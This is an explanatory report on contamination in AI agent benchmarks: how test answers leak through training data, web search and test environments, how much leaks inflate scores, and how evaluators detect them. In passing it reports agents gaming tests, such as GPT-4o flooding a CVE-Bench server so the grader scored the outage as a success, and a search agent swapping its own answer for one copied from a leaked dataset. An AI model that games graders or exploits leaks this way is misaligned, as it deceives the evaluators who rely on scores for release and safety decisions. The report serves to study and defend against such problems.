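# Benchmark contamination in tests of AI agents, and the case for deterministic offline tool environments

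## What an agent test consists of and what contamination does to it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a database query, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers, customers and governments test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They use the scores to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. If the agent has already seen the answers, or can look them up during the test, the scores are misleading because they rise without any gain in skill. Researchers call this contamination. One proposed remedy is to replace the live web with simulated tools that use fixed data and always return the same results for the same series of calls. Whether this helps depends on whether the agent saw the answers before the test or looks them up during it.

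### The parts of a test

Suppose a shop wants to know whether an agent can handle billing complaints. Its testers write a task: a customer, Ana Ruiz, says the shop charged her twice for order 1182, so find out whether she is right and, if she is, refund the extra charge. The agent gets three tools. It can look up a customer's orders, list the charges on an order, and refund a charge. Behind the tools sits a small database in which order 1182 has two charges of $40, a minute apart. That database is the environment, meaning everything the agent's tool calls can read or change during the test. (In a coding test the environment is often a whole computer with a command line, and there is far more in it to find.)

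A program runs the test by passing the task to the model, carrying out the model's tool calls, returning the results and stopping when the model is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the developer of the Claude models, divides this work between an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which sets up the tasks, records every step and adds up the scores. The score therefore measures the model and its harness together.

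The last part is the grader, the program or model that decides whether the agent solved the task. For Ana's order, a few lines of code can open the database after the run and check that exactly one of the two charges has the status "refunded" and that nothing else has changed. This check doesn't use what the agent wrote to Ana. Anthropic distinguishes between the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent can announce a booking that isn't in the database. Anthropic's example of a refund test also checks the records, but it adds checks on the transcript for whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, and, as judged by a second model, showed some empathy. Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so testers usually repeat each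 task and average the results.

Tests much like this one are widely used. In the retail part of τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, agents handle orders and returns for a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on it, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

### What counts as contamination

Ana's task assumes that the agent does not know which charge to refund before it looks. Contamination is access to information about test items (the individual tasks in a test) that the test assumes the agent lacks and that can distort its score. Whether a piece of information contaminates therefore depends on what the test assumes. Reading the shop's refund policy is part of Ana's task, so it is not contamination. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, tests whether an agent can find answers by searching the web, but finding a page that lists the questions with their answers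 is still contamination.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar criterion, which is that the agent has information beyond what the testers intended and beyond what the real setting would offer. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair old bugs in open-source software. Agents could read the code's later history, which could show how a bug was fixed. A programmer repairing the bug at the time would not have had that information.

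According to NIST's *Background* to that work (NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI), it does not matter whether the agent broke a rule. The evaluator's intent is what counts for the measurement, regardless of what the task prompt allowed or what the model should have understood. That seems right, since an agent that finds the answer by accident gets the same unearned point as one that searched for it.

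Contamination can also help a model without giving it the answer. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, named all four ranges that the hidden grading tests check. A model that knows the ranges can meet a requirement that others have to guess.

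Such information reaches an agent by three routes. In Ana's case they would look like this:

- **Training contamination.** The shop publishes its test tasks with their solutions, and a developer later collects the page as training text. The agent now refunds charge 7731 because the number was in its training data, and would do so without listing the charges at all.
- **Search-time contamination.** The testers add a web search to the tools, and the agent types in the wording of the complaint. Back comes a forum post in which somebody walks through this very task and names charge 7731.
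- **Environment leak.** Whoever built the database typed "duplicate, refund this one" into the notes on charge 7731. The tool that lists charges returns the note along with the amount.

Cutting off the web closes only the middle route, because the note is still in the database and the number is still in the model. Similarly, CAISI separates training contamination from the other kinds because an agent can find a solution during the test even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Environment leaks can also be mundane. CAISI's agents found a solution string in a configuration file on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage from the code history left by its own earlier attempts.

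### How much a leak adds to a score

A small model gives the size of the effect. Let *c* be the share of items that have leaked, *p* the probability that the agent solves a clean item, and *q* the probability that it solves a leaked one. Then

score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*

Without any leak the score would be *p*. Subtract that, and the inflation is

(1 − *c*)*p* + *cq* − *p* = *c*(*q* − *p*)

If 3% of the items on a hard test have leaked, and an agent solves 25% of the clean items and 45% of the leaked ones, its score is 0.97 × 25% + 0.03 × 45% = 25.6%. The leak inflates the score by 0.6 percentage points.

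Because the inflation is a product, even a large leak has little effect on the score if the other factor is close to zero. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, was contaminated for its models, with virtually no effect on the score. In this case *c* was large, but *q* was about equal to *p*.

Anthropic's BrowseComp results provide a value for every term in the formula. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its contamination check and found 11 questions that a team of agents running on the model had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the agents still answered 8 correctly. So *c* is 11 in 1,266, or 0.87%, *q* is 100% (the check had picked out solved questions), and *p* for these questions is 73%. The formula gives a drop of 0.24 points, which matches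 the change in the published score from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also found 11 such questions, but only 5 were answered correctly in the rerun, and the score dropped from 82.62% to 82.07%. (The six lost answers account for 0.47 points of that drop.) The weaker model lost about twice as much from the same number of questions because it could answer fewer of them without the leaks.

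Most evaluators cannot rerun a test with the leak removed. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on its clean part. In the symbols above, this equals *c*(*q* − *p*).

A harsher correction marks every leaked item wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this for four base models (models fresh from their first, broad training, answering questions without tools). ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from first place to last, and its average drops from 85.17 to 68.55. This correction subtracts the whole of *cq*, as if the model could not have solved any leaked item without the leak, so the detected leaks contributed at most 16.6 points. ERNIE would keep first place if it could have earned roughly 70% of those points without the leaks, but the correction alone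 doesn't show whether it could.

A leak worth about 0.6 points doesn't matter between models ten points apart, but the gaps at the top of a leaderboard are often smaller. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. The test has 500 problems, so the whole spread is under five problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 65.4% to 64.7%, and a leak worth 0.6 points to one side would account for nearly all of that lead. A leak changes the order only if some agents gain more from it than others. Unequal gains are likely because, as NIST points out, a loophole in effect penalizes models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

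Contamination is also a concern for safety thresholds. Anthropic has a suite of AI research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. If both scores were 0.006 lower, Opus 4.5 would fall below the threshold and Opus 4.6 would stay above it. Other margins are wider. On 45 hard SWE-bench problems, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average against a threshold of 22.5, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. A high score on these tests signals danger, so inflation errs towards caution. Inflation would be worse in a test that a model has to pass to count as safe.

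### Where the model is too simple

The formula treats an item as either leaked or clean, but real leaks come in degrees. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sort them into three grades: the search results point to pages about the benchmark, the agent finds the wording of the question, or it finds the question together with the answer. They ran Alibaba's research agent Tongyi DeepResearch on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. On the 23 questions where it found the answer but was not separately flagged for finding the wording alone, it scored 95.65%. On the 16 where it found only the wording, it scored 68.75%, well below its 92.78% on questions with no leak. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that a single *q* is not enough. In principle, the formula can be fixed by giving each grade its own share and success rate and adding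 up the terms *c*(*q* − *p*).

Contamination is even harder to delimit in training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of the questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions that still point to the answer. Singh and colleagues therefore give each item a contamination score between 0 and 1, and must then choose a cut-off. Papers also disagree about what counts as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes training on data from the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls that "benchmaxxing" and treats it separately, because the test's own examples never enter training. This report uses the narrower definition because practice on similar tasks gives the agent no information about the items themselves, though it may well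 produce scores that don't carry over to other work.

The more serious problem is that the formula treats leaked and clean items as equally hard. On MedQA, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 88.0% on the 401 questions where its searches turned up traces of the benchmark and 92.8% on the other 872. The formula then gives an inflation of *minus* 1.5 points, which would mean the leaks lowered the score. It is more likely that hard questions led to longer searches, which ran into more benchmark pages. The formula should replace *p* with the agent's success rate on the leaked items had they not leaked. If the 3% in the worked example were easy items that the agent would have solved 45% of the time anyway, the true inflation would be zero instead of 0.6 points.

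Wang and colleagues assume equal difficulty for their comparisons, and Singh and colleagues concede that such a comparison shows only a correlation. Anthropic's rerun with the leaks blocked avoids this problem because the same model answers the same questions both times. The equivalent for training contamination is to retrain the model without the leaked items, which almost nobody can afford at the scale of current models.

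### Two faults of a different kind

Suppose the grader for Ana's order checks only that *at least* one charge has the status "refunded". An agent that refunds both will pass, and the shop loses $40. The grader accepted wrong work, even though the agent had no information it should have lacked. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report from CAISI, Hamin and Edelman call exploiting such a flaw grader gaming, and they treat both it and contamination as forms of cheating. On CVE-Bench, for example, agents must break into a server through a particular security flaw. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted the outage as a success. Such tricks accounted for at least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's version of that test.

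Graders can also reject correct answers, which sometimes distorts a score by far more than any leak mentioned so far. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other things, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

The remaining fault is drift, a change in a live service or web page that alters a task between two runs. If the shop's test used a real payment company, and that company began requiring an extra field with every refund, an agent could pass in March and fail in June without being any worse. Fixed data prevents drift, but it doesn't remove the note on charge 7731, which will be there on every run.

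## How benchmark tasks, web pages and API material enter training data

Developers train language models on web text, public code and often logs from their own products. A benchmark can enter this data unintentionally, because a program that downloads public repositories in bulk also downloads the ones that contain test questions. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* that the training data of many modern models is only partly public, which leaves it uncertain whether a model has seen a given test item.

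### Paths into the training data

The most direct route into training data is through the benchmark's own files. If the shop puts Ana's task in a public code repository, the grader's code reveals charge 7731 even without a written solution. Someone then uploads a copy to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and someone else translates it into Spanish. These copies stay online even if the shop later deletes the original.

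Coding benchmarks often use material that was public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and that each problem pairs a bug report with the code change a human wrote to fix it. A model developer could remove every file that mentions SWE-bench and still train on the fixes, because the fixes are now part of the projects' code. The release notes for new versions also describe many of them.

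Documentation enters training data in a similar way. Companies that offer an API (the set of calls through which one program uses another) publish pages that list each call, its parameters and a sample response. If the shop's testers imitate a real payment company's refund call, the model may have already learned which fields to fill in. If they also paste the sample response into their test database, the model may have learned some of the test data too. Few measurements of this effect exist. The best-documented case, described below, is a parameter name that GPT-5.2 learned from a project's release notes.

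Training data can also include the web pages from which people write benchmark questions, even when the questions themselves are private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private genomics benchmark written from published case reports. Ordinary web crawls contain those reports, so a model can recall the link between a gene and a disease without having seen the question.

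Transcripts of agents at work are the newest path into training data. A transcript of a solved task contains the tool calls, the results and the final answer, so publishing it for others to check also publishes a worked solution. Developers do train on this kind of text. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents, and its *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model was trained on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. These are product logs, not published benchmark runs, but a model can learn from both in the same way.

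Cursor has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as an internal suite of tasks from real sessions in the editor. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record the questions they ask the model, and the code changes they then submit serve as the answers. Because the code is internal, a web crawler should never find it. In July 2026, however, Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the Grok 4.5 announcement that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally gone into the model's training data. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear, left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. It later added new tasks in CursorBench 4.0.

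A snapshot of the code could include changes that serve as answers, and keeping the test file secret would not have prevented that. The footnote doesn't mention the test questions, which may never have leaked.

### What a model can remember

Since contamination depends on what a test assumes, the same memory can be fair in one test and unfair in another.

Memory of an answer, such as the number of Ana's duplicate charge, is the easy case, because probably no agent test is designed for a model that already has it.

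Memory of a procedure is harder to judge. An agent that lists the charges, compares their times and refunds the later one may be using a skill it learned from thousands of billing disputes. It may instead have read the published solution to Ana's task, which is contamination, and the two transcripts could be identical. Angulo and colleagues also count a pattern as contamination when the item itself is new, if the model knows the template so well that it bypasses the intended reasoning. Under the narrower definition used so far, this is practice. Their remedy is useful under either definition. Before scoring, the evaluator chooses a fixed set of changes that don't affect the tested skill, such as new names and numbers, and then reports scores on both the original and changed versions.

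An agent trained on API material can recall that a refund call needs a charge number and an amount. Human programmers who have used the same payment service for years know this too, and employers pay for that knowledge. It would be odd to call such recall contamination in a test of whether agents can use the service. It is contamination if the test is designed for agents to learn an unfamiliar API from its documentation, or if the recalled name appears only in the hidden solution.

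Remembering facts is legitimate in a test of knowledge, but in a test of search it lets the agent skip the search. The problem is worse in a test of forecasting, because a model whose training data runs past the event can recall what happened. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a question that asks the model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, after researchers have already found the gene. A search for copied wording will miss this problem when the question is newly written, because its text does not appear in the training data.

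Withholding the test questions keeps a model from memorizing their wording and answers, but the model can still memorize public code, documentation and facts.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published its audit on February 23, 2026. It had created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having experts review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. In each problem, the model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken.

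OpenAI first suspected its own models, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Its hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the release notes list it under version 4.1. Remembering an interface is legitimate in everyday Django work, but here it revealed a hidden requirement of the test.

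To test whether other models had also memorized the problems, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each of the 500 problems. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and "gold patch", the original human-written fix. Over 15 turns, it could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target model's reply, based on what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific detail the target had revealed, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 could give away the answer in its questions, a second judge checked the strong cases for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI staff then manually reviewed the examples the company published.

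All three models gave up details:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a fragment of the bug report, about a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a condition on the password that the fragment did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function behind a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It quoted the four lines of code that the fix removed, and the comment above them word for word.
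- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It returned details of the description and the fix, down to the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

General skill can't easily explain a verbatim comment or a line number. But the audit only gives examples, and doesn't measure what share of the 500 problems each model remembered or how many points those memories added to its score. If memory explained all 31 of the near-impossible solutions, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. However, OpenAI documents the memory in only one of the 31 cases, so 6.2 points is an upper limit for this group of tasks.

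The audit also found faults in the problems themselves, which are unrelated to training data. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests check the fixes for three. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

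OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of these tasks without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%.

Together, the two findings mean that leaks inflate scores most on tasks where the grader is at fault. In the formula for inflation, *c*(*q* − *p*), an unfair test pushes *p*, the success rate without the leak, towards zero. But *q* stays high, because a model that remembers the required name still passes.

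### How much remembered code adds to a score

Two later studies supply some of the missing numbers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, began with their own memory test. Human experts split each bug report in SWE-bench Verified into pieces, from vague to specific, and revealed them one at a time to a model that could not see the code. After each piece, the experts checked whether the model's output contained correct details that they had not yet revealed. For every model in the study, more than 65% of the problems showed some leakage, and on more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual fix or of the tests.

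The lower figure is more convincing because the 65% includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which a good programmer can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the correct file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench problems and up to 53% on code from outside the benchmark. Much of this apparent recall therefore comes from knowing how software projects usually arrange their files.

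Chen and colleagues then disguised the code with software that reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the functions within each file and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A Django class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still had the bug. With all four changes, success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and renaming lowered them the most.

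The disguise might have lowered scores simply by making the problems harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on problems newer than the models. The agents took more steps on the disguised versions but solved as many problems as they did without the disguise. This is good evidence that scores fell on the older problems because the models could no longer draw on memory, although if the newer problems came from less famous projects, the models would also have had less general familiarity to lose. The experiment cannot separate memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with Django, and only memory of the fix is clearly contamination.

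*BenchChecker* (2026) takes a more direct approach by removing the contaminated problems that its detector finds. The top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard then lose up to 11.8% of their score, or about nine points for a score of 75%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder benchmark, the loss reaches 55.9%. The relative drop is over 20% on problems that take a human one to four hours, and less than 10% on those that take under an hour. The formula predicts larger relative drops on hard problems because *p* is low there. As in other such comparisons, though, the removed problems may also differ from the rest in difficulty.

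### The trouble with the replacement

In its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It had also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro with its interrogation method, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

It retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated them under a researcher's supervision and confirmed that 200 were broken. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that omitted a requirement, prompts that pointed to the wrong behavior, and tests so lax that an incomplete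 fix could pass. These are faults of task quality that would also affect a model that had never seen the code.

The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests explain part of this, but they were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. On the other broken tasks they passed, the models either guessed what the hidden tests required or already knew it, and the audit doesn't show which.

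*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. It lists memorization as a remaining limitation, since the public code and its fixes are older than the models being tested. Repairs still help indirectly, because when a test no longer requires a name missing from the prompt, a model can pass without having memorized that name.

### Questions that agents answer without searching

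Contamination also affects tests of web research. An agent without a browser should do badly on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested models without any tools and gave each one four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

This result could mean that the models were trained on BrowseComp's questions and answers, or that they learned the underlying facts from ordinary web pages. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Fan and colleagues favor broad knowledge and say that the problem is "not merely data contamination". That seems reasonable for most of the models. MiniMax stands out, however, because the other five scored between 19.7% and 25.5% on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Either a leaked answer key or unusually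 broad training data would produce such a gap.

Fan and colleagues used that fixed collection to test what search contributed. They left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. The average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% with no tools, and MiniMax dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. The agents apparently abandoned correct answers when they could not confirm them. Some may have declined to give an answer they couldn't support, which would be desirable in real use. Much of the apparent research on BrowseComp is agents checking guesses. Even with the documents available, more than half of the search queries contained ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and after retrieving a useful document, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

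To remove this advantage, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact from the preceding 90 days, such as a film release, a sports result or a newly disclosed software flaw. They excluded questions about events that had made world news and questions whose answers might soon change. Verifiers then searched for older pages with the same information and discarded a question if those pages could replace all the recent ones. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

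With tools, all eleven models did worse than on BrowseComp. The drops ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. Difficulty is an unlikely cause, since human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The order of the models changed as well:

| Model | BrowseComp | Rank | LiveBrowseComp | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 1 | 41.5% | 2 |
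| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 2 | 43.2% | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 4 | 33.9% | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 9 | 28.0% | 11 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 11 | 37.6% | 6 |

BrowseComp still identifies the top models fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the order of those in the middle. The same three models lead both BrowseComp and the new test, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. Fan and colleagues' conclusion that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new test is therefore a little strong.

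A model that knows an answer from an encyclopedia may not be contaminated, since it has no information about the test item itself, and a user who wants the answer will be happy to get it quickly. But the score is then weak evidence of how the model will perform when the user asks something new. The 90-day questions separate recall from the ability to answer new questions only until the facts behind them enter the training data of later models.

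### How evaluators detect training contamination

A developer can search its own training data for text that also appears in the test, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. This finds exact copies but misses rewritten ones. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on rephrased test items.

Outsiders can examine only the model, for example by comparing its answers with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, does this for successful solutions. Claude Opus 4.7's similarity to the official code was 0.10 and 0.16 on scales from 0 to 1, which is evidence against word-for-word copying. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model remembers the idea of a fix and writes its own code.

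Where a model's internal probabilities are available, evaluators can also test whether it assigns suspiciously high probability to the benchmark text. These tests appear to work well when the "seen" and "unseen" texts differ in age or topic, because almost any method can then tell them apart. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that such tests perform near chance when the two groups are alike. A method that uses the model's internal activity scored 54.0 and 51.9 on texts that had appeared once or twice in training, little better than the 50 expected from guessing.

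OpenAI's audit used elicitation, which means prompting a model to get it to reproduce memorized text. Success can be almost conclusive evidence of memorization, but failure proves little because a different prompt might have worked. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes requesting a solution in several separate sessions, on the theory that a model with a memorized answer will produce the same one each time. However, the answers would presumably also match if the bug were easy and had one obvious fix.

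#### Canary strings

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique piece of text such as a label followed by random characters, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then remove files containing the string from their training data. If a model later produces the string, it was evidently trained on at least one file that contained it.

Both uses have gaps. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that filtering works only if developers know about the canary and choose to act on it, and a developer who wants a higher score will not. The practice also has not spread since the BIG-bench benchmark adopted it. According to *Excess Separability*, the widely used tests ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no canary. A canary also protects only the file it is in. Someone who quotes a question on a forum will probably leave it out,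 and Django's source code never had one.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, tries to use a canary to detect leaks of its private set as well as training on its public files. It publishes a 28-character string in its public repository and attaches the same string to every item of the private set. A model that reproduces the string may have trained on the public files. If its developer never had access to those files, the private set must have leaked. The software also looks for near matches, in case a model reproduces the string with a wrong character or a missing end. The inference about the private set is weak because outsiders can seldom establish that a developer never downloaded the public repository.

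OpenAI recommends password protection for benchmark files in addition to strict filtering by canary. *Excess Separability* also suggests setting aside a random part of the items and releasing it separately, which is easy to do at the start. Because the split is random, the two parts should be equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it. This works only as long as the part set aside stays out of training data.

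#### Falling scores after the training cutoff

The last common method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model can't have memorized questions that appeared after the cutoff, so evaluators often take higher scores on the older questions as a sign of contamination. Several models showed this pattern on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems.

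In *Test of Time*, a paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show that rewriting the questions can make the gap disappear. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from them into 1,643 questions that each need more than five steps of reasoning. Eight models answered these questions without web access. If memory of the papers had helped, scores should have been lower on questions from papers published after each model's cutoff, but they were 2.19 percentage points higher on average.

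Zhang and colleagues then made simpler questions from the same source material by blanking out important terms in the papers' abstracts and asking models to fill them in. On these questions, scores mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on papers from the team's own collection, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three others on papers from an earlier study. The gaps are small, and one model improved slightly on one of the three scoring methods, but the direction is fairly consistent and opposite to the result for the reasoning questions.

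Rewording had a similar effect on other material. After o4-mini reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's decline from 7.59 to 4.99 points and turned GPT-4's decline of 1.04 points into a gain of 2.81.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reworded questions were free of contamination, using OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and 40 papers they knew to be in that data. For each paper they wrote a fill-in question and a reasoning question, then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. With the fill-in question, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and was always in the top three. With the reasoning question, it ranked first in 17.5% and in the top three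 in 25%. The model had trained on all 40 papers, but it seems to have drawn on them directly when the question repeated their wording and much less when it didn't.

So steady performance across the cutoff does not show that a model is uncontaminated, as Zhang and colleagues say. A decline is also ambiguous, because newer questions may be harder or may concern facts that the model had no chance to learn. Agent tests often describe old bugs or old web pages in new words, so it is easier to misinterpret steady performance than a decline in these tests.

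Since no single method is reliable, some researchers want developers to publish what they checked. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks every leaderboard to report its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Anthropic already does something similar. According to *SWE Atlas*, it screens three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorization and excludes the flagged problems from its headline results. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each score. The form accepts "unknown" as an answer, which will often be the only honest one when a model's training data is secret.

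## How agents find answers during the test

Using a benchmark newer than the model rules out training contamination, but an agent with web search can still find the answers online. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and the shop publishes Ana's task in March. If someone posts a solution in April, the agent can find it during a test in May.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, called the problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They define it as an agent retrieving material that contains clues to the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". This includes a copy of the test questions with their answers, or a forum post that discusses one of the questions. It excludes a medical article that happens to contain the answer, because the article was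 not derived from the test.

The definition leaves out the published fixes for SWE-bench's bugs, which are older than the benchmark and so don't derive from it. An agent that copies one of these fixes has still read the reference solution. The term therefore needs to cover any test material that the agent retrieves from the web, even if it is older than the benchmark.

### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

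In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the AI search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They used three benchmarks that developers also use to test models without web search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered the GPQA questions four times.

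Han and colleagues logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a leak whenever an address on Hugging Face contained the benchmark's name. On HLE, this happened for 3.36% to 3.44% of the questions, depending on the agent. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. This method misses copies of the benchmark on other sites or under other names, and it doesn't show whether the agent saw the answer on the page.

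People had to request access to the HLE and GPQA files on Hugging Face, a restriction meant to prevent this. But other users uploaded open copies, some after removing the canary string. In one log, Sonar Deep Research reached a wrong answer on its own, then found such a copy and submitted the official answer instead.

On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the leaked questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate. The leaked questions could simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the questions for which the agents had found a copy. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

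Like Anthropic's rerun on BrowseComp, rerunning leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked gives much better evidence than comparing leaked and clean questions. On GPQA, the agents did slightly worse on leaked questions than on clean ones, so the comparison alone would suggest that the leaks were harmless. But when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research lost accuracy on the leaked questions. These questions were probably harder than average, which hid the benefit of the leak. The rerun may understate the benefit, since an agent that can't reach Hugging Face might find the same answer elsewhere. The groups are small, though, with 34 to 86 answers per agent and benchmark.

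The effect on the whole score is modest. If the 15% is in percentage points, a leak on 3.4% of the questions inflates the HLE score by about half a point. That would not have changed the order of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, since o3 led by 2.2 points. Han and colleagues cite this narrow lead to argue that 3% can be decisive on a benchmark like HLE, but 3% is the share of questions with a leak, not the increase in the score.

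Blocking one site says little about leaks on the rest of the web, so Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under five search conditions:

- **Default:** the agent can search everything.
- **No search:** it has to answer from memory and reasoning.
- **Hugging Face blocked:** it can search everything else.
- **Hugging Face only:** it can search nothing else.
- **Date cutoff:** it can search only pages from before the benchmark's release.

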